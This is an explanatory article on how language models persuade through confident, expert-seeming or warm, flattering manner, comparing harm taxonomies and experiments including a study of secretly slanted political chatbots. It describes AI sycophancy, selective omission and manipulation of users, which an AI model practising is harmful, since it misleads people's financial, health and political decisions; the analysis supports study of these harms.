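# Authoritative and attractive persuasiveness in large language models: how it is classified as a harm, measured and limited

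## What it means for a language model to be authoritative and attractive

Authoritative and attractive persuasiveness is the power of a large language model to change what people believe or do through the manner of its answers rather than the facts in them. A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting the next words from patterns in a vast body of earlier writing. An authoritative manner makes the model seem expert through confidence, formal and fluent prose, dense detail, citations and claimed credentials. An attractive manner makes it likeable through features such as warmth, flattery, agreement, signs of similarity to the user and a human-like persona.

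"Authoritative and attractive persuasiveness" is a descriptive phrase, and no major classification of AI harms is known to use it as a category. Researchers study the subject under several headings, including persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy).

An example helps to keep the ideas apart. A person with $20,000 in a savings account asks a chatbot whether to move the money into a certain investment fund. The fund has returned 9% a year on average over the past decade. It also charges a high annual fee, and in one year of that decade it lost a third of its value. Suppose the chatbot gives one of three answers:

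- The false answer: the fund has never had a losing year, so the user should move the money.
- The expert answer: the fund has averaged 9% a year, a correct figure, which the chatbot delivers in the voice of a financial analyst, with a reference to the fund's annual report, a remark about "risk-adjusted performance" and a firm recommendation to move the money. The fee and the bad year do not appear.
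- The warm answer: the same facts, the same omissions and the same recommendation, but the chatbot opens by praising the user for thinking ahead and agrees that leaving cash in the bank feels like a waste.

A fact-checker would catch the false answer and pass the other two, although any of the three could move the money.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers the definitions that fit this subject best. It divides influence into coercion (incentives a person cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm), exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion (shaping a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist).

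Persuasion takes two forms, rational persuasion and manipulation. Outputs of either kind are likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive outputs use relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs, but manipulation can also work without falsehood, for example by playing on someone's guilt. Either form of persuasion can lead to harmful outcomes, but on this account only manipulation also harms people through the way it persuades them.

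The false answer is easy to classify because it misrepresents the fund. The expert answer is harder to classify because its facts are true and relevant, which looks like rational persuasion, yet a user who knew about the fee and the bad year might well decide differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses the selective use of facts to support a case to illustrate that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

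El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that an argument in technical terms the audience cannot follow is not rational persuasion, however sound it is. They class it as manipulation in disguise. So the remark about risk-adjusted performance might be a reason for a retired accountant but a mere show of expertise for someone who has never owned a share.

Definitions also differ over intent. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) count only intentional attempts to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction as persuasion. That suits experiments in which a researcher has told the model what to argue for. It fits less well with an ordinary assistant that nobody instructed to sell the fund, and researchers dispute whether language models can have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen suggest explaining apparently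 purposeful behaviour by examples in the training text, rewards during later training, or instructions in the conversation. They keep the term "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but produce misleading output when rewards or instructions favour it. A chatbot that got the fund's record wrong by accident would still be deceiving in their broad usage, though they grant that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion by how an output is likely to affect the user, regardless of what caused it. That seems the more useful test for an authoritative or attractive manner, which may arise as a by-product of training.

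Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. An influential account by Daniel Susser and colleagues makes covertness part of the definition, while Michael Klenk argues that there are counterexamples. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to rate 42 influence techniques. They had predicted that people would see manipulative and coercive techniques as the most covert, but participants rated these as overt and high in harm, and persuasive techniques as covert and low in harm. This does not settle the philosophical question, because manipulation and coercion fell into a single cluster, and coercion includes threats, which are hard to miss. It does suggest that friendliness can escape notice more easily than pressure, and Muir and colleagues warn that even benign techniques such as humour can covertly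 get past a person's defences. A user may not notice the flattery in the warm answer, or may recognise it and still be moved by it.

### Why a source persuades apart from its arguments

The expert answer and the warm answer contain the same facts, so any difference in their effect must come from how the user sees the source. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) revisits a social psychology model from the 1950s that distinguishes three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment, and the source's power comes from controlling these. In identification, a person accepts influence to keep up a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are. The source's power is attractiveness, which Kelman defines as having qualities that make a continued relationship desirable. In internalization, a person adopts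 a view because it fits their own values, and the source's power is credibility, meaning expertness and trustworthiness.

Kelman tested the model with Black college freshmen in the United States, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as powerful, attractive, credible or, in the control version, low in all three qualities. The students then answered three questionnaires under different conditions. The powerful speaker's influence on their opinions depended on their thinking that the speaker could see their answers. The attractive speaker's influence depended on the speaker being fresh in their minds, and the credible speaker's influence depended on neither. If the result held for chatbots, a charming assistant's influence would last only while the user had the relationship in mind,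 whereas advice from an apparently expert assistant would become part of the user's own thinking. That is an extrapolation from students who each heard one recorded interview with a human speaker, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day is reminded of it often.

William McGuire, another psychologist, later broke attractiveness down into similarity, familiarity and likeability. Marketing researchers still use this scheme. In *Exploring consumer responses to official endorsement*, a study of officials who endorse products in live streams, similarity means a perceived resemblance in background or outlook, familiarity means how much the receiver knows about the source, and likeability covers both looks and a friendly personality. A text chatbot can be attractive without looks by echoing the user's opinions, becoming familiar through daily use and being unfailingly friendly.

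Authority and liking are two of the six principles in Robert Cialdini's popular account of influence. The principle of authority, according to Knowledge@W. P. Carey's *The gentle science of persuasion, part five* (2007), is that people think they will do better by following legitimate experts, because experts know more. This is usually sensible, since most people cannot check a surgeon's reasoning. It becomes a problem when the signs of expertise appear without the expertise, and a language model can easily produce those signs on any subject. Cialdini names similarity and praise as especially dependable causes of liking, and gives the example of the Tupperware party, where guests buy partly to please a hostess they are fond of.

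*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion to explain when a source's authority or attractiveness outweighs the arguments. On the central route, a person thinks carefully about the merits of the case. On the peripheral route, a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive source, persuades the person without their examining the arguments. Which route people take depends on their motivation and ability to think the matter through, and the two routes are the ends of a continuum. Petty and Cacioppo hold that opinions formed on the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-arguments.

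*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the trade-off between a source's expertise and the quality of its arguments. In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation. Some believed the case had been prepared by a commission under a Princeton professor, others by a high-school class. Some thought the exam might be introduced the following year, others in ten years. When the exam was ten years off, the source's expertise significantly affected how much students agreed. When the exam might affect the students themselves, expertise had no significant effect and the quality of the arguments mattered more.

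Students in the same experiment also rated how qualified the author seemed on an 11-point scale. The prestigious commission scored 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. The arguments made a bigger difference than these credentials. Students who heard the strong arguments, which included statistics and data, rated the author 7.6, while those who heard the weak ones gave a rating of 4.9. A chatbot that fills its answer with figures may therefore seem expert without claiming any credentials.

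Liking follows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In Chaiken (1980), *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal. Among students who did not expect to discuss the topic later, the flattering administrator shifted opinion by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale and the insulting one by 1.18. About ten days later, the flattering administrator's effect had shrunk to 1.65. Students who expected a discussion responded to the number of arguments, and the administrator's likeability made no significant difference to them. The difference in likeability's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant in this experiment, although a second experiment supported it. There was also no neutral administrator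 for comparison, so the insults may account for part of the gap in persuasion.

Chaiken's students also rated the flattering administrator as more expert, trustworthy, sincere and unbiased, so warmth added some authority. This does not always happen. In the second experiment, the likeable speaker gave one argument while the other gave five, and the likeable speaker came across as less sincere. Still, the first result is a reason not to treat authoritative and attractive manners as entirely separate, and a chatbot can use both in the same sentence.

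Kelman's model differs from the two-route account, as Kelman acknowledges. In Kelman's model, influence from a credible source leads to internalization, the most self-sustaining kind of change. Petty and colleagues reply that someone who changes their mind merely because an expert endorses a view, without thinking about the issue, has taken the peripheral route, and that such changes tend to fade. Which account fits the expert answer depends on what the user does with it. A user who works through the 9% figure and makes it part of a plan may hold the belief for years, while one who just defers may lose it within a week but could already have moved the money by then.

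A source's authority or attractiveness can sway people even when the stakes are high and they have reason to think carefully. In the savings example, the user has every motive to get the answer right but may have no idea how to weigh a fee against a return. Petty and Cacioppo note that motivated people who can't judge a message may have to fall back on cues such as the source's credibility. The Missouri students, by contrast, were well placed to judge an argument about exams. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* explains that an expert or likeable source can also bias how people process the arguments themselves, even when they are motivated and able to judge them.

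### How training can reward both manners

Developers first train a model to predict text. Much human writing is meant to persuade, so the model can pick up persuasive styles at this stage, as Jones and Bergen point out. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those.

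This rewards whichever answer raters prefer. Suppose raters see the expert answer next to a hedged one that mentions the fee and the bad year. A rater who knows little about funds may well think the confident answer is more competent. Another may prefer the warm answer because it is more pleasant to read. Both preferences go into the training, even though nobody asked for a persuasive model. A rater who knew the fund's record might mark down both the confident and the warm answer for what they leave out, so how strongly training favors such answers depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they can check.

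El-Sayed and colleagues say that training models by rewarding what people like induces false confidence and positive feedback to the user, and they link both behaviours to sycophancy. Jones and Bergen suggest that developers who rewarded persuasion directly could end up with models that exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance in ways the developers do not understand. This is conjecture, and it requires much stronger assumptions than the milder claim that rewarding what people like produces some confidence and flattery that accuracy does not justify.

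The result may be a persuasive bias, a term with no settled definition in the research. It is most useful for describing a model's systematic tilt toward one conclusion, or toward winning agreement, that the model's manner makes effective. A chatbot that recommends the fund to nearly everyone, always mentioning the 9% and never the fee, is tilted toward a conclusion. If it instead tells keen users to buy and nervous users to stay in cash, with equal assurance and the same omissions, it is tilted toward agreement. The user with $20,000 sees only one answer and can't detect either tilt, because that requires comparing many answers given to different users.

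## Where harm taxonomies place persuasion

The developers, auditors and regulators responsible for finding such a tilt often work from published lists of the harms AI can cause. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) designed the list in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* to double as a checklist, because safety engineers who work through a list are less likely to overlook something. But a harm that isn't listed separately is easy to miss. The main lists have categories for false content, for people who misuse a model and for users who trust it too much. A true but one-sided recommendation from an ordinary assistant, like the expert answer or the warm answer about the fund, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

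### An early split between falsehood and trust

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sets out 21 risks in six areas and marks each risk as observed or anticipated. It has no separate area for persuasion and discusses it mostly under misinformation harms, which come from a model giving false or misleading information, and human-computer interaction harms, which come from users trusting a model too much or treating it as human.

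The false answer about the fund is a misinformation harm. The expert answer may be one too, because Weidinger and colleagues point out that leaving out critical information can cause a harmful false belief even when nothing in the answer is false. But their account of where misinformation comes from doesn't fit the expert answer well. They explain that models learn which words are likely to follow which, and that likely sentences are not always true. This explains why a chatbot might invent a figure, but not why it would get the 9% right and regularly leave out the fee.

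They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. If a user checks every answer from the less accurate model and none from the more accurate one, then over 1,000 answers from each, the user catches all 500 of the first model's errors and none of the second model's ten. This argument appears under misinformation, although it is about trust.

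An authoritative manner appears in the other area, in an invented exchange where a chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. Weidinger and colleagues use the exchange to show how a human-like chatbot can lead people to overestimate what it can do, and they cite an experiment in which people found information more credible when it came from a more human-like chatbot. This area also has a heading for manipulation, but the discussion is mostly about chatbots getting private information out of people. They do note that someone can steer a conversation unnoticed, by framing the debate or choosing the themes, and that this can change what the other person believes. In 2021 they classed the risk as anticipated.

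### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues, whose definitions of persuasion and manipulation this account follows, start instead by distinguishing outcome harm, which follows from what a person comes to believe or do, from process harm, which lies in the manipulation itself. Manipulation harms the person by bypassing their reasoning or working against it. If the warm answer flatters the user into buying the fund and the fund then doubles in value, the user suffers no financial harm, but the process harm remains.

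El-Sayed and colleagues sort outcome harms into eight types, with examples such as these:

- Economic: a mental health chatbot persuades a user to avoid public places, and the user eventually quits their job.
- Physical: a user follows a model's incorrect treatment plan and misses out on effective care.
- Environmental: a model talks a farmer into using an unsafe pesticide.
- Psychological: a chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then doesn't look for professional help.
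- Sociocultural: a romantic companion chatbot persuades the user that nobody else cares for them as much.
- Political: a voting-advice chatbot persuades a user to support a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values.
- Privacy: a model persuades someone to hand over passwords or the answers to security questions.
- Autonomy: a user relies on a model for big decisions about work and relationships, and loses the habit of thinking them through.

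A loss on the fund would be economic harm. Autonomy appears on both sides of the scheme. A single act of manipulation harms a person's autonomy as it happens, while the autonomy harm in the list is dependence that builds up over time.

They focus on process harm partly because technology companies have mostly dealt with outcomes, for instance by banning content that encourages self-harm. Outcomes are also hard to foresee, since advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They argue that nearly everyone agrees manipulation is wrong, and that it makes bad outcomes more likely because it leaves people less able to choose well. The claim about agreement is convincing for gaslighting (trying to make someone doubt their sense of reality), but less so for a friendly tone or a selective set of facts, which people meet every day in advertising and conversation.

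### Six mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues then list six psychological mechanisms through which a model can persuade. For each mechanism, they identify the model features that contribute to it and how likely it is to cause process harm.

| Mechanism | Features of the model | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers whatever the context; realistic synthetic content with no label; misrepresented identity; fake expertise or false authority | Higher |
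| Manipulative strategies | Pressure to conform; stirring up fear, guilt and other negative emotions; gaslighting; setting groups against each other; scapegoating; threats; unfounded guarantees and illusory rewards | Higher |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; shared interests; mirroring the user; praise and flattery; sycophancy and agreeableness; talk of a relationship with the user | Intermediate |
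| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Speaking as "I"; a human name or role; simulated emotion; tone of voice; for avatars and robots, also appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring on a first figure; default options; decoys; framing a choice as a gain or a loss; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user; using identifying details; adapting to preferences, views, personality or mood | Lower |

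El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception first because, in their view, it always bypasses a person's reasoning. Trust and rapport can help a sound argument as easily as a manipulative one, but they still carry some risk, partly because a warm manner suggests feelings that, in the researchers' view, an AI system cannot have. Personalisation ranks last because good advisers often tailor their reasons to the person, for example by suggesting a break from work to someone with a history of burnout. The researchers say the ranking is "not an exact science" and is meant to help decide which mechanisms to tackle first.

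The two kinds of manner are in different rows of the table. False authority is under deception, which has the highest risk, and flattery and agreement are under trust and rapport. This split makes sense because a claim to expertise can be false in a way that a compliment usually isn't. Confidence is harder to place. Under fake expertise, El-Sayed and colleagues describe models that confidently state nonsensical or false information. The expert answer is factually correct, so it fits that feature's name better than its description. False confidence also appears under personalisation, as a by-product of training on human feedback. The same assured tone could therefore rank at the top or bottom of the table, depending on whether an assessor sees it as a false claim or as a response to the user's taste. El-Sayed and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that one feature can contribute to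 several mechanisms.

Both savings answers also involve cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as omitting relevant information or sharing it selectively. The omission that makes the answers misleading is therefore in one row, and the manner that makes them effective is in others. An assessor would have to combine these rows to describe either answer fully.

### What other lists require

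More general classifications tend to count persuasiveness as a harm only under some condition, most often that the content is wrong. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies and sorts harms by stage, from the collection of training data to uses in fields such as medicine and education. The closest entry to an authoritative manner in its main lists is "overconfident incorrect responses", under quality and reliability. In support, it cites research in which ChatGPT's stated probabilities exceeded its accuracy by 15 percentage points. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards institute NIST, likewise lists "confabulation", meaning confidently stated but false content, and notes that people often believe it because of its confident tone.

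Gipiškis and colleagues give persuasion its own heading under "agency", next to deception and a model's ability to copy itself. They describe it as a model's capacity to "convince their users of incorrect information". A correct but lopsided case for the fund therefore falls outside this description, though it might come under their broader entry for deceptive behaviour, which covers outputs that reliably mislead people. They list one risk and no countermeasures under persuasion, whereas under deception they suggest tests for truthfulness and ways of examining a model's internal workings.

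Another common condition is that a malicious person is using the model. Chen and colleagues list "social engineering enhancement" (help with tricking people into giving up information or access) among security and privacy attacks. Under deceptive practices, they cite an automated call centre whose persuasive sales patter doubled the success rate of scams in a test. Persuasion appears in their evidence mainly as a criminal's tool. Their section on emerging harms deals with groups of cooperating AI agents, where one agent's mistake can grow as others confirm it, and does not cover the ordinary assistant.

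The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts "influence and manipulation" under malicious use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarises malicious use as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm. An assistant that recommends the fund of its own accord doesn't fit that description, because nobody is intentionally using it to cause harm. Judging only by the report's headings, this case could instead fit under reliability challenges, which are listed among malfunctions, or risks to human autonomy, which are listed among systemic risks.

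Slattery (2026), in MIT's *The AI risk repository*, counts 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Here too, manipulation is grouped with crime, in a subdomain called "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". But the repository also sorts every risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. This is useful for persuasion because it distinguishes deliberate human misuse, such as a scammer using a model to empty someone's savings account, from unintended harm by a released AI system, such as a chatbot that oversells an investment fund as a by-product of its training.

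The remaining headings concern the user's trust. The repository lists "Overreliance and unsafe use". NIST lists "human-AI configuration", which includes treating a system as human, relying on it too much and becoming emotionally entangled with it. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could group this with misuse by humans, which seems unfair to someone who simply believed a friendly chatbot. The closest match to the expert answer in these general lists is NIST's definition of "information integrity", because it covers content that may not "acknowledge uncertainties", whether or not the content is false.

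The table below shows where each classification would probably put the three answers. These placements are inferences from the headings and definitions, because none of the classifications discusses such a case.

| Classification | False answer | Expert answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms, because of the omissions; overreliance | Overreliance; misinformation harms, because of the omissions |
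| El-Sayed and colleagues | Deception | Cherry-picking; arguably fake expertise | Flattery and agreement, under trust and rapport; cherry-picking |
| Chen and colleagues | Factual errors; overconfident incorrect responses | No clear place | No clear place |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Persuasion; deceptive behaviour | Deceptive behaviour, if it reliably misleads | Deceptive behaviour, if it reliably misleads |
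| NIST | Confabulation | Information integrity; over-reliance | Over-reliance or emotional entanglement; information integrity |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | False or misleading information | The same, if the omissions count as misleading; overreliance | Overreliance; the same doubt about omissions |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Reliability challenges | Possibly risks to human autonomy | Possibly risks to human autonomy |

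The false answer clearly fits a category in every row. How the other two are classified depends largely on how broadly an assessor reads "misleading", so two careful people could easily classify the same conversation differently.

### What incident reports pick up

A classification can also start from reported incidents. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) took 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and sorted them by hand into 41 harms. They recorded 68 cases of spreading misconceptions or false beliefs, but only four of coercion or manipulation, one of over-reliance and one of lost autonomy or agency. There were 95 cases of political manipulation, but those mostly involved deepfakes and other fabrications meant to sway the public.

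The incident data don't establish that manipulation by chatbots is rare. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and Li and colleagues warn that harms which build up over time are therefore unlikely to appear. Sensational cases may also attract more reports. The two researchers who sorted the incidents recorded at most two harms for each, choosing the most severe, so they could have recorded a large loss but not the manipulation that led to it. Someone who bought a fund after hearing only its good points may also never realize there was anything to report.

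One incident, in which a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, shows how much this method depends on outcomes. When reports did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case, so they treated the user's decision as a mistake. Someone looking for process harm could have ignored the dog's prospects and asked how the chatbot persuaded the user, for example with facts about the illness or by playing on guilt.

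The AI Incident Database sorts incidents by the subdomains of MIT's AI risk taxonomy. One listing shows 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 105 under false or misleading information. The larger figure isn't a count of manipulative conversations, because that category also includes every kind of scam.

### Is a true but one-sided answer harmless?

In their scheme, El-Sayed and colleagues claim that rational persuasion does no process harm. Does this mean the expert answer does none either, since all its facts are correct?

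El-Sayed and colleagues say that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information. They give the example of someone persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. If the user moves all $20,000 into the fund and needs the money after another year like the bad one, about $13,300 will be left before the fee is deducted.

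Whether the process is harmful is less clear. In the allergy example, the missing fact was unavailable, so nobody withheld it. But the fund's annual report, which the chatbot cites, would normally include both the fee and the bad year. Leaving them out looks like cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues say carries some process harm. An assessor can therefore use the scheme to flag the expert answer, provided they look beyond the stated facts and notice the omission.

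Cherry-picking is hard to judge because every answer leaves something out. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that any conversation has to organise information somehow, and they call it manipulation only in cases such as exploiting a bias to hide or distract from the most relevant facts. They don't say how to identify those facts. A reasonable test would be whether the missing fact would have changed a typical user's decision. The fund's fee might, but its manager's name probably wouldn't. Which facts matter also depends on the user. One bad year matters much less to someone investing for thirty years than to someone who needs a deposit for a flat next spring. One reason El-Sayed and colleagues gave for focusing on process was that assessors could judge it without knowing the context. That works for threats and gaslighting, but assessors need the context to judge cherry-picking.

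El-Sayed and colleagues do not list density as a feature, and including many facts that the user can follow is, if anything, a strength. But detail can make a source seem more expert, as it did for the Missouri students, and an answer with ten figures may give the reader less reason to suspect that an eleventh is missing. If so, density is harmful because it makes the omission harder to notice, and a dense answer that included the fee would have no fault except its length.

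One-sidedness can also be harmless when the user has asked for it. Someone who tells a chatbot to make the best possible case for the fund knows the answer will be one-sided and can ask for the case against. The expert answer is different because it looks like balanced advice.

### The argument over a separate category

The main argument for giving this kind of persuasion its own category is that most of the existing headings in the table require a false statement, a bad actor or a gullible user. An assistant can talk a sensible person into a poor decision without any of these, by being fluent, agreeable and selective about what it mentions.

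A separate category might also point to better remedies. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the origin of a harm can show how to reduce it. Developers can address falsehood by improving accuracy, misuse by limiting access, and excessive trust by warning users. None of these would remove a tilt that comes from rewarding answers people like. If the argument about the 99% accurate model is correct, greater accuracy could even make the problem worse, because users would have even less reason to look for what was missing.

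A sceptic can object that "authoritative and attractive persuasiveness" may be a convenient label but identifies no harm that manipulation and overreliance leave out. On this view, the warm answer consists of flattery, agreement and cherry-picking, all of which El-Sayed and colleagues list in their table, and a user who follows it without checking is over-relying on the model. The expert answer can be divided into existing categories in much the same way.

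A related objection is that manner isn't a harm. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish a harm, which is damage or loss to people, property or the environment, from a risk source, which can give rise to harm. An expert tone and a friendly one are risk sources. They can also be useful, as when a chatbot firmly tells someone with chest pains to call an ambulance, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly seek out persuasion when they sign up for coaching or weight-loss programmes. A category defined by manner would include these cases. It would also add to the fragmentation of existing frameworks, which Slattery says already hinders a coordinated response.

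Existing taxonomies suggest that adding a heading for persuasion would achieve little by itself. Li and colleagues had headings for manipulation and over-reliance but found only five cases across the two. Gipiškis and colleagues have a heading for persuasion, but they define it to cover only cases where the information is incorrect.

On balance, the sceptics' case against adding a new top-level harm is stronger. Dropping the requirement of falsehood or malice from the existing headings, and recording the manner of persuasion as a cause, would close most of the gap. The MIT repository already separates causes from domains, so an entry could list an economic loss as caused by one-sided advice in an expert's voice without needing a new category of harm.

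Persuasive bias is harder to place in these taxonomies because it is a property of many answers taken together. Manipulation and overreliance describe what happens to one user, and each recommendation of the fund might look defensible by itself. NIST's closest category is "harmful bias or homogenization", which includes an undesired sameness that skews a model's outputs and leads to poor decisions. That would cover a chatbot that steers nearly everyone into the same fund, but not one that tells each user what they were hoping to hear, since those answers differ from user to user.

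## How persuasive harm differs from misinformation

Misinformation is false or partly false information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A fact-checker picks out a claim, compares it with the best available evidence and rates it. This method checks one stated claim at a time, so it can't detect a fact that a model's answer leaves out or a slant that only appears across hundreds of conversations.

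### True content that still misleads

Health advice provides some clear examples. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran six online focus groups in the United States with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid addiction or intimate partner violence. The groups watched ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview answer questions adapted from real social media posts, then discussed the answers. From these discussions, the researchers identified nine types of low-quality information, only one of which is misinformation. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

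| Type | What goes wrong | Would checking each claim catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Something in the answer is false | Yes |
| Dangerous advice | Following the advice could put someone at risk | Rarely, since advice is not a factual claim |
| Oversimplified answers | One answer for people with different medical and family histories | Sometimes |
| Omission of critical details | Advice on a violent partner with no safety plan | No |
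| Exaggeration | Overstated benefits, risks or severity | Often, if the claim is specific |
| Biased statements | The answer favours one group or perspective | Sometimes |
| Outdated or non-representative conclusions | Old data, or data that ignore differences between people | Yes, if the checker has better data |
| Contradictory or confusing statements | Answers conflict or are unclear | Partly |
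| Incorrect prioritisation | The order or emphasis does not match what matters most | No |

One professional explained that telling an abusive partner about new boundaries can trigger more abuse, although setting boundaries sounds like sensible advice. Participants also noticed that models often answer in lists, which readers may take as a ranking even if nobody intended one. If a list puts "set clear boundaries" first and "make a safety plan" seventh, the order could lead to someone getting hurt even if every item is defensible.

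A sample of twenty people is too small to show how often these failings occur, and the researchers had told them beforehand that models can be inaccurate, which may have led them to look for faults. But Zhou and colleagues also conclude that fact-checking alone cannot deal with omission or wrong prioritisation. This conclusion doesn't depend on the sample size, because fact-checking only tests whether the claims made are true.

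### Selection and emphasis

Two experiments tested whether slant changes decisions. For the first, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) had six models summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives this as 26.5% of reviews, but the average includes the interviews. Averaging the figures for individual models gives about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

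A summary can change a review's label without distorting the review. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer called a tablet fun, useful for the price and sometimes very fast, but complained about its storage and battery and decided to return it. The summary kept the complaints and the return but left out the price and the speed, and the label went from neutral to negative. Nothing in the summary was false, and a shopper might reasonably think "negative" fit the reviewer's verdict better than "neutral" did. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that summarising always involves choosing what to leave out, and asked for a comparison with human summaries. Alessa and colleagues accepted that their study doesn't show whether models do worse than people.

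The team then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios after reading either an original review or a model's summary. The researchers chose cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original. The gap is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, though the announcement describes it as "32% more likely". Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

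Such reversals are uncommon. An earlier version of the paper gives the direction of the changes for four of the models, and only about 4% of their review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. So the experiment shows that a favourable rewrite can have a large effect, but not that AI summaries generally increase sales.

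The researchers measured the summaries' tone, not the truth of each statement, so the summaries may also have contained false statements. ScienceBlog describes a headlamp summary that dropped complaints about a stiff headband and a fiddly charging port. What remained could be true of the headlamp and still misrepresent the reviewer, and a shopper would need the original review to notice. A separate task about news stories produced the 60% hallucination (making things up) rate that Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly attributes to questions about the products, so that rate doesn't measure the summaries' accuracy.

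Asking a model to be fair did not help much. Alessa and colleagues told one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to be an unbiased summariser and to preserve the tone of the text. The share of reviews whose label changed rose from 14.5% to 15.2%.

In the second experiment, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced the slant on purpose. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, they recruited 299 Americans, almost evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. Each discussed political questions with a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a city mayor and divided a budget between four areas, then discussed their choices with the chatbot and made a final decision. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their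 party.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Participants also gave opinions on little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after discussing them with a chatbot. Here too, a chatbot that leaned against someone's party could shift their view. The results were less uniform, because on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved people in a liberal direction and the liberal chatbot moved them no further.

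Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion techniques among the three chatbots in the budget task. However, the conservative chatbot emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. About 54% of participants with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant. The study found no sign that noticing it protected them, although it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

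This analysis covered techniques and emphasis, not whether individual statements were true, so falsehoods may also have played a part. For instance, all three chatbots often oversimplified the consequences of a choice. But a fact-checker can't rate the view that veterans deserve a bigger share of the budget. The experiment shows that a deliberately slanted chatbot can sway people in about five exchanges. It used only one model, which is now old, and it can't show how slanted ordinary assistants are.

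### Confidence and careless speech

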